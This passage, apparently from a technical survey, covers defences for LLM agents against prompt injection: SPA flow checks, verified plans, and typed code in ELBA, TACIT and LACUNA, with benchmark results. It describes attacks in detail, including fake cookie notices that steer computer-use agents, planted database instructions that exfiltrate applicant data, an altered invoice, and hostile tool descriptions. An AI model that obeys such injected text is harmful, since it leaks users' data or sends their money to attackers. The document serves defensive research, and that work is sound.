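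Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering. Their planner cannot see the screen, so it has to write branches for whatever might appear there. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks, and many of the plans included a step for dismissing cookie notices. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model returned the notice's position, and the agent carried out the click already in its plan, which took it to the attacker's website.

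Neither of the two defences tested was reliable. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure exposed the fake notice in a static advertisement but not in an interactive one. Asking other models for a second opinion could not separate fake notices from real ones without also disrupting legitimate tasks. Policies also help little, because a click at a given point on the screen might close a notice or authorise a payment.

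### When one agent instructs another

Many systems divide work among several agents, one of which instructs the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three CaMeL agents that had no policies on tool arguments. They asked it to send a colleague named Julie a summary of the job applicants in a database. The coordinating agent got the records from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise them, and told a notification agent to send Julie the summary.

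The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. It didn't affect the first two agents' plans, because their planners never saw the records. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's planner read the planted instruction and added a call to email the applicants' details to the attacker. The attack worked even though each agent followed a plan based only on input it treated as trusted.

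The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The receiving planner reads the instructions and gets the data as variables that keep their tags. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks therefore seldom exploited the weakness, but the applicant example shows that an attacker who knows about it can. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer legitimate tasks, though the drop was small with the strongest models.

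## Checking a complete plan before it runs

If the planner writes a whole program before any tool runs, a static analyser again has code to check, with the tool calls and their order written out. It can then reject a bad program before the agent opens an email or moves any money. But the check has to run without the contents of the emails, which the agent has not yet read.

### A language with six kinds of step

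The system described in *SPA*, also called SPA, calls its planner once for each request. The planner reads the request, the descriptions of the available tools and short descriptions of results stored from earlier requests. It replies with a list of steps in a small language designed to be easy to check:

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| `retrieve` | Loads a stored result from an earlier request |
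| `tool` | Calls a tool, the only step that can change anything outside the agent |
| `q-llm` | Has a quarantined model turn text into a record with fixed fields |
| `display` | Shows something to the user |
| `condition` | Runs one of two lists of steps |
| `loop` | Runs a list of steps once for each item in a collection |

The language lacks most of the features programmers expect. A tool's arguments can be constants, variables or fields of variables, but the planner cannot add numbers or join pieces of text. Each condition makes a single comparison, so the planner must nest conditions to express "and" or "or". Each variable receives a value only once, and a variable set inside a branch does not exist outside it. These rules make every dependency visible in the text of the plan. They also rule out Fenton's program, which leaked a bank balance by changing a variable in one branch and leaving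 it unchanged in the other.

The analyser goes through the plan in order and works out a label for every value. For each tool, the company has set a limit, which is the most secret and least trusted input the tool may receive, and a label for the data the tool returns. If a step uses the variables x₁ to xₙ, its label is

label(step) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

Here pc (program counter) is the label of whatever determined that this step would run. It starts as the label of the user's request. Inside a condition, it also takes on the labels of the values compared, and inside a loop, the label of the collection being looped over. A tool call passes if the step's label is at or below the tool's limit in the lattice. The call's result then gets the step's label joined with the tool's own output label. The analyser checks both branches of every condition because either could run.

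### The altered invoice, line by line

The employee asks her agent to pay the invoice in the supplier's latest email, in which an attacker has changed the account number. In simplified notation, the planner might write:

```
1  tool     read_email("Acme", "latest")                  → email
2  q-llm    "Find the account number and amount" (email)  → bill
3  tool     send_payment(bill.account, bill.amount)       → receipt
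4  display  "Invoice paid", receipt
```

Suppose that her request is trusted and public, that `read_email` returns untrusted, public text, and that the limit for `send_payment` is (trusted, secret).

The planner wrote both arguments on line 1 after reading only trusted text, so they have the same label as the request. The call passes, and `email` becomes untrusted because outsiders write emails.

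On line 2, the quarantined model has no tools, so there is no limit to check. The variable `bill` inherits the label of `email`, because a number extracted from untrusted text is no more trustworthy than the text itself.

On line 3, the analyser computes

(trusted, public) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, public)

Untrusted is above trusted in the lattice, so the call exceeds the limit of `send_payment`, and the analyser rejects the whole plan before line 1 runs. The employee gets a failure message, and the attacker gets no money. The analyser rejects the plan before the agent has opened the email, and without seeing the account number. It would reject the plan at the same line, for the same reason, if the invoice were honest.

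Splitting the job over two days does not help the attacker. If the employee asks only for the invoice details on Monday, a plan with lines 1 and 2 and a `display` step passes. SPA then stores the value of `bill`, its label, and a description of its format and purpose that the planner wrote. When she asks on Tuesday to pay the invoice, the planner reads only the description. It writes a `retrieve` step, which returns the value with its label, so `send_payment` fails as before.

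### What the flow checks cost

The researchers tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their own version of it. AgentDojo-MQ splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five successive requests, so that later requests need earlier results. They ran 949 attacks against each set-up. To see what the flow checks contributed, they also ran SPA with the checks turned off but the plan still fixed in advance.

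| Benchmark | Flow checks | Utility without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

These averages give more weight to workplaces with more attacks. The agent completed 51 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks with the checks off and 27 with them on, counting each task once.

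Fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. With the checks off, four of the 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, all in one banking task. There, the quarantined model's output carried the attacker's text into tools that should have received only trusted input, causing three unauthorised transfers and a changed password. The flow checks blocked all four. The 0.2% on AgentDojo-MQ is two runs, which AgentDojo counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

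The flow checks give up 24 tasks. They stop only four attacks because a fixed plan already defeats most injected instructions, and AgentDojo leaves out attacks like the altered invoice, which the checks are meant to stop. The researchers also consider the benchmark's attacks a weak test of text that lies dormant in memory until a later request.

With the checks on, SPA rejected about 53% of all AgentDojo runs for a forbidden flow. The checks made it fail 10 of the 40 office tasks, 6 of the 21 Slack tasks, 7 of the 20 travel tasks and 1 of the 16 banking tasks. The banking figure probably understates the effect of the checks, because five banking tasks pass AgentDojo's test even when the agent does nothing, so SPA still passes them when it rejects their plans.

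### Why honest plans fail

One cause, which the summary for the manager illustrates, is that SPA has a single limit for all of a tool's arguments. The manager's address is trusted because the planner wrote it, but the summary is untrusted because it comes from the supplier's email. If `send_email` accepts only trusted input, the summary's label blocks the whole call. The company could raise the limit so that the tool accepts untrusted input, but then the agent could also send mail to an address that the quarantined model had found in an attacker's text. CaMeL's policies allow a separate rule for each argument, which would avoid this choice.

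The other cause is harder to remove. Suppose the employee states the amount in her request, and the planner acts like a careful clerk, paying only if the invoice matches the company's records:

```
1  tool       lookup_account("Acme")                 → known
2  tool       read_email("Acme", "latest")           → email
3  q-llm      "Find the account number" (email)      → bill
4  condition  bill.account equals known
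5      tool   send_payment(known, 4200)              → receipt
```

Both arguments on line 5 are trusted, and the money can only go to the account on file. SPA still rejects the plan because line 4 compares something from the email, which makes pc untrusted on line 5. The sender can affect whether the payment happens, but only by preventing it. If the planner deleted lines 2 to 4 and paid the account on file without looking at the invoice, the plan would pass.

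SPA cannot accept the clerk's plan because its language has no way to endorse the result of the comparison. *SPA* suggests adding endorsement after an explicit check, labels for single fields, and separate requirements for each argument. Each would recover some of the lost tasks, but a mistake in an endorsement can let an attack through.

### Rules about what a plan does

Labels that describe where data comes from and where it may go don't show whether a plan deletes too many files. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) proposes checking generated plans against formal statements of what they should achieve. The model generates a workflow, and the program runs it only after a verifier has checked it. Meijer compares this with Java and .NET, which verify compiled code before executing it.

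In one of the essay's examples, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The deletion tool accepts patterns, so the model writes a one-step plan, `delete_file("*.txt")`. Let F be the set of files before the plan runs and F′ the set afterwards. An obvious specification of the request is

foo.txt ∉ F′ and bar.txt ∉ F′

The plan satisfies it, since deleting every text file deletes those two. What's missing is a frame condition, which states what must stay the same:

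for every other file f, f ∈ F′ if and only if f ∈ F

Now the plan fails the check, because F might contain `notes.txt`. The verifier cannot read the folder's contents, so it has to reject the plan even if the folder holds only the two unwanted files. A plan that deletes those two files by name passes regardless of what else the folder contains.

Someone has to write a specification like this for each request, and if a model writes it, the proof guarantees what the user wanted only if the model understood the request correctly. Other rules need to be written only once, such as Meijer's rule that no data from the tool that fetches emails may reach the body of a message addressed outside the company. Analysers such as CodeQL could check this rule, and it would catch a plan that copies the user's mail to an outsider because a tool's description contained an instruction to do so. Meijer reports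 no measurements of how well the approach works.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar approach on 207 tasks. A planner writes a graph of steps, and the Dafny verifier checks that every tool receives valid input, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys the company's rules. In the main example, an airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and only after the agent has confirmed that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights. The planner's first plan looks up the booking, calculates its age, and cancels if it is under 24 hours old. To check the second rule, the verifier records the tool calls on each path. The path that ends in a cancellation contains no check for flown flights, so the plan fails verification before any tool runs.

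Soteria then sends the error back to the planner, which can repair the plan and resubmit it a limited number of times. SPA withholds this feedback so that nobody can keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. That worry seems overstated when the verifier is sound, because retrying cannot get a plan past a rule that it breaks. The feedback also contains no untrusted data if the verifier produces it before any tool has run. Retrying can still lead a planner to a gap in the rules, as with the missing frame condition, but a second attempt may well be worth that risk if the verifier rejects half of an agent's plans.

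According to He and colleagues, Soteria had no rule violations and an average success rate 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. A language model carries out Soteria's plans and may depart from them, and some plans run after only partial verification, so a monitor checks every call during the run. Because the monitor would prevent violations even if the plans were bad, the higher success rate is better evidence for planning in advance than the lack of violations.

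*Lean4Agent* checks workflows for steps that need something no earlier step provides. In one workflow for repairing software, each step started without memory of the conversation, but the last step needed details from earlier steps to verify the repair. Before the workflow ran, the checker detected that those details would be missing. Workflows that passed the check solved 58% of a set of hard programming tasks, compared with 43% for those that failed. On a set of questions about AI papers, the figures were 37% and 28%. Each comparison covered only three passing and three failing workflows, so the gaps may partly reflect other differences between them.

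### Planning without reading tool descriptions

A planner that never reads emails can still read an attacker's words in a tool's description. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an attack on a system called IsolateGPT, using two taxi apps that estimate fares. The description of one app contained an instruction for the planner to leave out the other. IsolateGPT followed the instruction, and the user saw only one fare.

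The ACE system hides the installed apps from its planner. The planner writes a program from the user's request alone, inventing the tools it needs, such as a document loader and a text summariser. A second model then looks for an installed app to fill each role. It judges each pairing separately, so one app's description cannot affect how the model judges another. If several apps fit, ACE prefers combinations that need fewer privileges. A malicious app can still be chosen by describing itself as, for example, a fare calculator, but it cannot add steps to the program.

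Once every role has an app, ACE checks the flows. The user has to label the data sources, and ACE cannot detect a leak from a source with the wrong label. This short program from the paper shows why loops need care:

```
1  a = ""
2  repeat 4 times:
3      network_send(a)
4      a = load_bank_details()
```

In the first iteration of the loop, line 3 sends an empty string. Line 4 then puts bank details into `a`, and line 3 sends them in the next iteration. To catch this, ACE analyses the loop body repeatedly until no label changes. On the second pass, `a` has the label "financial", which `network_send` may not receive, so ACE rejects the program.

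ACE stopped all 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in app output. This follows from its design, in which no model reads what an app returns. ACE chose the right app and ran it without error in 75.2% of cases. In most of the others, it failed to find a matching app.

SPA has an optional mode that works the same way, but about three quarters of runs in that mode ended because SPA could not match a tool. Utility without attacks was only 14.1%, even with the flow checks off. The model was small, but the tasks were also harder to match. Li and colleagues found the right app 82% of the time in tests where each request called for one app. If matches succeed independently at that rate, all four matches in a plan that needs four different tools would succeed only 45% of the time.

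### Branches, values and second plans

A planner that cannot see the screen needs many branches, which make its plans long. The plans that Foerster and colleagues measured averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, and about half their steps were fallbacks that did not run. But without instructions to verify each step and plan for failure, the same agent solved only 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 35 with those instructions. Of 109 tasks that the unprotected agent had solved, the protected agent solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five when Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, operated the computer.

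Each fallback also gives an attacker another branch to choose. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such attacks, which succeeded against an ordinary dual-LLM agent 89.5% of the time. In the paper's defence, COBRA, a trusted model sets limits for every branch before the run, such as which websites the branch may contact and which values it may send. During the run, ordinary code checks each outgoing request against the current branch's limits.

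COBRA stopped every attack in the benchmark and kept 97% of the dual-LLM agent's utility when there were no attacks. Zingrillo and colleagues designed each group of attacks to test one part of COBRA, so the perfect score is not surprising. COBRA also stopped all 1,259 attacks within its threat model on four benchmarks by other researchers, which is more impressive.

SPA decides everything before the run, so it has to treat all supplier emails alike. COBRA fixes the limits in advance but generally has to wait for the run to get the values. If a task needs a sensitive value that neither the request nor an approved source supplies, COBRA asks the user for it while planning. The employee could then enter the supplier's account number herself, which stops the fraud unless she copies the number from the invoice.

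A fixed plan fails when something happens that none of its branches covers. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, point out that this can happen without an attacker. For example, a software package may be missing, and someone debugging a program cannot list beforehand which files she will need to read. They argue that general-purpose agents must be able to replan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, a 2025 guide, recommends calling a model after every step to decide whether to continue, write a new plan or stop.

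That call is useful only if the model learns what happened, and this information may include text written by an attacker. Suppose a payment fails, and the agent finds an email from the supplier's mailbox saying that the firm has changed banks. If the planner reads the email and writes a new plan, the email can influence the agent's next actions, as it could in an ordinary agent loop. Xiang and colleagues would let a model judge changes to a plan only if it sees narrow, structured information and not arbitrary text. For example, the planner might learn that the payment failed with the code "account closed", but not read the email. An attacker could then do no more than choose among a few codes, but the agent might lack the details it needs to recover.

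AgentDojo gives little evidence of how much this matters, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require a new plan or an updated policy, by the count that Xiang and colleagues cite. The 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026) require planning along the way, and almost all of the ten defences tested on them either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

An analyser could check each new plan as it appears, but the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that offered a sound guarantee before execution for plans that an agent assembles in response to what it discovers. Under SPA's rules, if a planner writes its second plan after reading an untrusted email, every constant in that plan is untrusted, and so is the decision to run each step. The analyser could still check the plan soundly, but it would reject every call that requires trusted input, including a payment to the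 account on file.

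## Types and capabilities for code the model writes

An agent that replans after reading an email never has a complete plan for an analyser to check, but its plan can be checked one piece at a time. If the model writes each piece as program code, a compiler can check it before any of it runs. The model then sees the results of running it and writes the next piece.

### Checking one piece at a time

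A type describes what kind of value an expression produces, such as a number, a piece of text or a list of dates, and a compiler rejects code whose types don't fit together. To use this on an agent, the developer puts a call to a function, usually named `agent`, at the point in the program where the model should act. The call includes a task in plain English, and the surrounding code determines what type of result is needed. When the program reaches the call, it does the following:

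```
1  code = model(task, expected_type, available_names)
2  errors = compile(code, expected_type, available_names)
3  if there are no errors: run the code and return its result
4  else: add the errors to the task and go to line 1, up to a set limit
```

Line 2 is static analysis of a single piece of code, because the compiler examines every branch of the piece before its first instruction runs. For the agent as a whole, it is a run-time check, because the piece did not exist until earlier pieces had run. Nobody can tell before the agent starts whether the compiler will reject a later piece and leave the user's task half finished, but a developer can be sure in advance that no piece will run without passing the compiler's checks.

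*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program with an account balance of 100 asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model writes one line that subtracts 50 and another that returns a sentence about the balance. A scripting language would carry out the subtraction before reaching the error. The compiler rejects both lines together, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. This protection covers only the current piece of code, so if three earlier pieces sent emails, rejecting the fourth does not unsend the emails.

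Requiring a whole number also doesn't prevent a leak. To prevent one, the types have to describe what the code may do to the outside world.

### References that carry permission

*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) introduced the word "capability" in a design for computers that many people could use at once. Each computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a block of memory, and states what the computation may do with it, for example read it but not change it. A program uses a capability by giving its position in the list, so it cannot even refer to an object that isn't there.

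Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, applies the idea to programming languages. In an object-capability language, a reference to an object is itself permission to use it. This works only if code cannot forge references. It can create a new object or receive a reference from code that already has one, but it cannot build a reference out of numbers or text. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, stress that a capability is an object reference and does not behave like a key or a ticket.

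The supplier agent's `send_email` tool takes the address as text, so any code that can call it can email anyone. Suppose the program instead gives the model's code an object called `manager` with a single operation, `send(text)`. The code can then email only the manager. Putting an address in the attacker's sentence in white type no longer works, because the code needs an object to send email and text can't contain one. Objects can also divide up permissions. Miller gives an example in which two objects share a hidden counter that one can only raise and the other can only lower. Code that has only the first object can't lower the counter.

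The tags that CaMeL calls capabilities are labels, and holding a tagged value does not give code the right to do anything. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts CaMeL, which tracks taint on data during the run, with its own system, which tracks capabilities on code before it runs.

### A bibliography the agent cannot invent

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) proposes writing the whole agent in one typed language, including the developer's code and everything the model writes. The Haskell version is called ELBA. The paper's main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications.

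If the agent could run any code, it could invent an entry and write it straight to the file. A developer could prevent this by offering a single tool that fetches an entry and saves it. But then the agent couldn't use code to sort the entries by year, and the model would have to look through them one by one to find the earliest.

ELBA's solution is a small library with three functions. In simplified form, their types are:

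```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

The input comes before the arrow and the result after it. The first function turns a search phrase into a list of publication identifiers (DOIs). The second fetches the entry for one identifier, and the third adds an entry to the file.

`appendToBibFile` accepts only a `Trusted Bib`. The library hides the constructor that creates `Trusted` values, so the model's code can get a `Trusted Bib` only from `dblpFetchBib`. The code can read the entry and compare it with others, but it can't alter the entry or make its own.

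`BibIO` prevents the model's code from using Haskell's standard function for writing files. In Haskell, an operation's type shows which effects it can have. The standard function has the type `IO`, which allows any input or output. The developer tells ELBA that the model's code must have the type `BibIO ()`, meaning that it may use the library's three operations and returns no value. Code that calls the standard function anywhere therefore has the wrong type.

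| What the model's code tries to do | Compiler's decision |
|---|---|
| Wrap an invented entry in `Trusted` | Reject, because the constructor is hidden |
| Write an invented entry with the standard file function | Reject, because the effect is `IO` and not `BibIO` |
| Fetch ten entries, sort them by year and add the earliest | Accept |
| Add a genuine entry on the wrong subject | Accept |

The last row shows a limit of the method. The types guarantee where an entry came from, but not that it belongs in the bibliography.

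Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 computer science topics, comparing ELBA with an ordinary agent that had a web search tool. Both used Claude Sonnet 5. The ordinary agent got the authors, year or DOI wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA made no such errors in 925. The ordinary agent also used about 65 times as many input tokens as ELBA.

The same technique would help with the altered invoice. Suppose `lookup_account` returns a `Trusted Account`, and `send_payment` accepts no other kind of account. Code that pays the number in the email will not compile. The careful clerk's plan, which pays the account on file only if the invoice matches it, will compile, although SPA rejected it. `Trusted` describes only the origin of the account number, while SPA's labels also cover whatever influenced the decision to pay, so the type is more permissive but gives a weaker guarantee. After reading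 a hostile email, the model could still write code that compiles and pays the right supplier ten times, or pays another supplier whose account is on file.

### Each new piece under the same limits

An agent often needs one result before it can choose its next action, so ELBA lets the model's code call `agent` again. In the bibliography example, the model might first write code that searches for "differential privacy" and stops if there are no results. Otherwise, the code fetches the first entry and calls `agent` with that entry in the new prompt. The model can then choose whether to refine the search or write to the file.

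The second call is inside code of type `BibIO ()`, so Haskell infers that the call's result must also have that type. The new code therefore gets the same three operations as its parent. If the fetched entry contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the model may follow it, but the resulting code will not compile.

A parent can also set tighter limits. If it asks a sub-agent for a plain whole number, the sub-agent's code can calculate but can't have any effects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a public web calculator could work this way. If a visitor asked it to delete every file on the server and then compute the factorial of 5, the compiler would reject any program that included the deletion. The parent can't loosen the limits, because code of type `BibIO ()` can't contain a sub-agent of type `IO ()`.

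Zhou and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let traces(e) be the set of all sequences of observable tool calls that program e can make. A property P of such sets is guaranteed by a type t if, for every program e in the language,

if e has type t, then P(traces(e)) holds

The theorem states that any property guaranteed for ordinary programs also holds for programs that contain agent calls. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary function that returns code, and gives each agent call a limit n on how deeply further calls may be nested. It then replaces every agent call with an ordinary function that gets code from the model, compiles it and runs it. At depth 0, this function returns nothing. At depth n + 1, any agent calls in the new code have depth at most n, so they can be replaced by induction. The result is an ordinary program with the same type and traces as the original, so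 the property holds for both.

Like Moon and Varshney's proofs about the agent loop, this theorem assumes nothing about the model's intentions or ability. It guarantees a property for code the model writes only if the language or library already guarantees that property for code people write.

### Where ELBA still checks during the run

Some facts are not available to a compiler, such as which files exist on a disk, so ELBA's file library divides its checks between compile time and run time. Code refers to files through values of type `Path`, which are capabilities. The developer grants a `Path` for one folder, and code can narrow it with the operator `//`, so that `root // "input.txt"` is a single file in that folder. Code that tries to read the text `"/etc/passwd"` fails to compile because text is not a `Path`. The compiler accepts `root // "../../etc/passwd"` because it has the right type,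 but at run time `//` finds the file's actual location, following any links, and fails if it is outside the folder. The compiler ensures that no file operation skips this run-time check.

Many coding agents instead compare the text of each command with lists of what is allowed and forbidden. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 report of a fault in Claude Code, which checked only the first of several commands joined by `&&`. Even a correctly implemented check can miss a forbidden file if the agent opens it from a short Python program.

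ELBA's rules about information flow come from LIO, a Haskell library. Every LIO computation has a current label that rises as it reads data. If the computation then tries to write somewhere its label does not permit, the library raises an error. In one example, the code compiles and fetches a page from phony.com, but it is stopped when it tries to send the page's contents to a destination that requires more trustworthy data. The type guarantees that the code uses only LIO's operations, and those operations check the labels.

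A refusal can therefore come after the code has changed something. ELBA prompts the model to retry only after type errors, which occur before the piece of code has called any tools.

If an agent had only a single current label, reading one stranger's message would restrict everything it did afterwards. LIO avoids this with a function called `toLabeled`, which runs a sub-agent separately and lets only that sub-agent's label rise. The parent receives a sealed result, which it can pass to a tool that checks the recipient and the label, but reading the contents would raise the parent's label. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a more general dual-LLM pattern. The quarantined model in the dual-LLM pattern has no tools, while a sub-agent in ELBA may use any that its label still permits.

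### Sub-agents that obey the attacker

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA and CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4). Under ELBA's policy, a model that reads untrusted data drops to the privileges of whoever supplied the data. Both systems resisted all 105 standard attacks, with every model and in each of three wordings. They did so even with their policies turned off, so the standard attacks could not measure what the policies add.

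To find out, the researchers simulated sub-agents that had fallen for an injection. A sub-agent normally receives a task followed by the data to work on. Whenever the data contained the marker that AgentDojo puts before an attacker's instructions, the modified program removed the real task and sent only the data. The attacker's text thus became the sub-agent's whole prompt. They ran the 105 pairs seven times, for 735 trials with each model:

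| Model | Attacks resisted, policy on | Attacks resisted, policy off | Tasks completed, policy on | Tasks completed, policy off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

AgentDojo counted 29 of the 2,940 protected trials as successful attacks because the agent opened a particular web address. The researchers reviewed all 29 and found that no data had leaked and opening the page broke no rule.

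Between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded with the policy off, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it on. Ordinary code enforces the policy, so one would expect it to stop every attack if the rules cover the attackers' goals and the library has no relevant bugs. The experiment is a useful test of both conditions, but it covers only five goals in one simulated workplace. The policy also reduced the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

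The comparison with CaMeL used the standard attacks. The ranges cover the four models and, under attack, the three wordings:

| System | Policies | Tasks completed without attacks (of 21) | Tasks completed under attack (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBA | On | 8–10 | 40–52 |
| CaMeL | On | 4–6 | 22–30 |
| ELBA | Off | 14–18 | 78–93 |
| CaMeL | Off | 13–17 | 55–84 |

With policies on, ELBA completed nearly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. With policies off and no attacks, their completion rates were too close to tell apart on 21 tasks. ELBA took about three times as long to run because it asks the model for new code as results come in, while CaMeL has the model write one program at the start.

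Part of ELBA's advantage probably comes from that flexibility, since Costa and colleagues count 9 of the 21 Slack tasks as data dependent. But ELBA also had its own policies, and some of the gap may exist because they suit these tasks better. The Slack results don't show how much each factor contributed.

Writing Haskell was not much of an obstacle for the model. It needed a retry about once every eight runs, and only 7 of 2,688 runs failed because it never produced code that compiled.

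### Secrets that code can use but not reveal

Odersky and colleagues' system, TACIT, has agents submit code in Scala, a widely used language, instead of calling tools. Any agent can connect to it. TACIT is meant to let an agent work with secrets even if an attacker controls the model that runs the agent.

TACIT relies on capture checking, a Scala feature that records in a value's type which capabilities it can use. A function that takes text and sends it through a capability called `mail` has the type `String ->{mail} Unit`, with the capability listed in braces. A function of type `String -> String` has no list, so it can't use any capabilities. Such a function, called pure, can compute a result from its input, but it can't send a message, write a file or affect anything else.

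TACIT wraps each secret in a container called `Classified`. Code can't take the secret out, but it can use an operation called `map` to apply a pure function to it, and the result comes back in another container. With the supplier's account number, this looks as follows:

```
1  account = readClassified("acme-account.txt")
2  account.map(n => n.takeRight(4))
3  account.map(n => { mail.send(n); n })
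4  account.map(n => { if (n.startsWith("4")) mail.send("ok"); n })
```

The compiler accepts line 2, which extracts the last four digits, and the digits stay sealed. It rejects lines 3 and 4 because their functions use `mail`, even though the message in line 4 is only "ok". Line 4 is an implicit flow, like the email about a customer's balance, so a taint tracker would miss it. Capture checking catches it because a function that can see the secret is not allowed to send anything. Odersky and colleagues call this local purity, since the rest of the program can still have effects.

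TACIT does not cover timing, so a function could leak information by taking longer for some secrets than for others. An error such as a division by zero could also reveal something, so TACIT catches errors during the run and turns them into ordinary values, which can be sealed like any others.

The types also limit how long a permission lasts. An agent that needs files receives a file-system capability inside a block of code, and the compiler rejects the code if the block returns anything that can still use the capability. Without that rule, the block could return a function that reads a file, and later code could call it.

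Secrets must also stay out of the model's conversation, because a mark on the data would be lost there. When code prints a sealed value, the user sees the contents, but the agent's model sees only `Classified(****)`. If the user asks for a summary of a secret contract, the agent's code can pass the document to a second, trusted model on the company's own machines, which returns a sealed summary. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the code can compute the length with `map` and print it without revealing it to the agent's model.

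To test this, the researchers put passwords and confidential documents in a software project and ran 131 trials with each of two models. In 120 of them, an ordinary task came with one of ten injections. In the other 11, the user asked for the secrets directly or claimed to have the authority to see them. With the secrets sealed, neither model revealed any. With the secrets in plain text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed some in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Sealing did not reduce the number of tasks completed. Sonnet completed 99% of tasks with sealing and 83% without it, though Odersky and colleagues suspect the lower figure partly reflects time limits and pauses to warn the user about injections.

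TACIT was also tested on all four AgentDojo workplaces. The benchmark recorded one successful attack, in which the agent booked the correct hotel but quoted reviews that recommended another. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in every workplace, for example 53% against 81% in the office suite. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, each system completed more tasks than the other in two workplaces. The CaMeL figures come from CaMeL's own paper, so the conditions may have differed, but they are a reason not to conclude from ELBA's Slack results that typed code always completes more tasks than a fixed program.

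Writing typed code had little effect on ordinary performance. In simulated customer-service conversations, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with normal tool calls. On 300 real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without. At most 8% of the pieces of code in the customer-service tests needed a retry.

### LACUNA

In TACIT, the loop that runs the agent stays outside the typed program. LACUNA, a later system from the same group, moves the loop inside, as ELBA does. Model-written code can call the model again, and the compiler checks each new piece of code against the variables and capabilities available at that point. A function that processes a secret can call the trusted local model, which then writes code with access to the secret. The compiler checks that code as part of a pure function, so it can't send the secret anywhere.

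Zhao and colleagues gave each AgentDojo agent only the capabilities its task required, yet 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded. They note that their method does not stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability the task needs. A payment agent needs permission to pay, and the altered invoice makes it use that permission to pay the wrong account.

LACUNA's performance on ordinary tasks was also less encouraging than TACIT's. The paper describes its results on 392 customer-service tasks as on par with a normal agent's, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA solved 76% of them and the normal agent solved 90%. With a smaller model, LACUNA solved 29% and the normal agent 33%. On one group of tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the smaller model's code. Rejecting code prevents it from doing harm but doesn't complete the customer's task. Stronger models should have less trouble, since these failures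 come from badly written Scala.

### What has to be trusted

These designs don't require anyone to trust the model that writes the code, but their guarantees depend on the compiler, the libraries and the policy.

Haskell and Scala both have features that let code get around the type system. Haskell has a function that hides an effect inside a value that looks pure, and Scala has unchecked type conversions and reflection. ELBA and TACIT therefore compile the model's code in restricted versions of Haskell and Scala that forbid such features. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the core of capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues leave open a proof that Scala's restricted version delivers the promised safety. Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* still lists capture checking as experimental but expected to become stable soon.

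Compilers mostly deal with programmers who make honest mistakes. But an attacker who controls the model can submit one strange program after another and read the error messages, so an obscure compiler bug could let the code escape its restrictions. People have begun to look for such bugs. *Making the AI agents safe with Scala* (Biały and Warchoł, 2026), an October 2026 conference talk, presented an agent for everyday use that is built on TACIT. The talk's materials include exercises in which frontier AI models searched for exploits against TACIT.

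The libraries need the same scrutiny, because they contain the code that actually writes files and sends messages. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines long, which a person can review. TACIT also lets library programmers mark a module as safe when it uses forbidden features internally, and the programmer is then responsible for making sure that it is safe. If a library starts an external program, the types don't apply to that program, and TACIT can only restrict which commands the agent runs. TACIT's protection of secrets assumes that the trusted local model keeps no record of what it reads.

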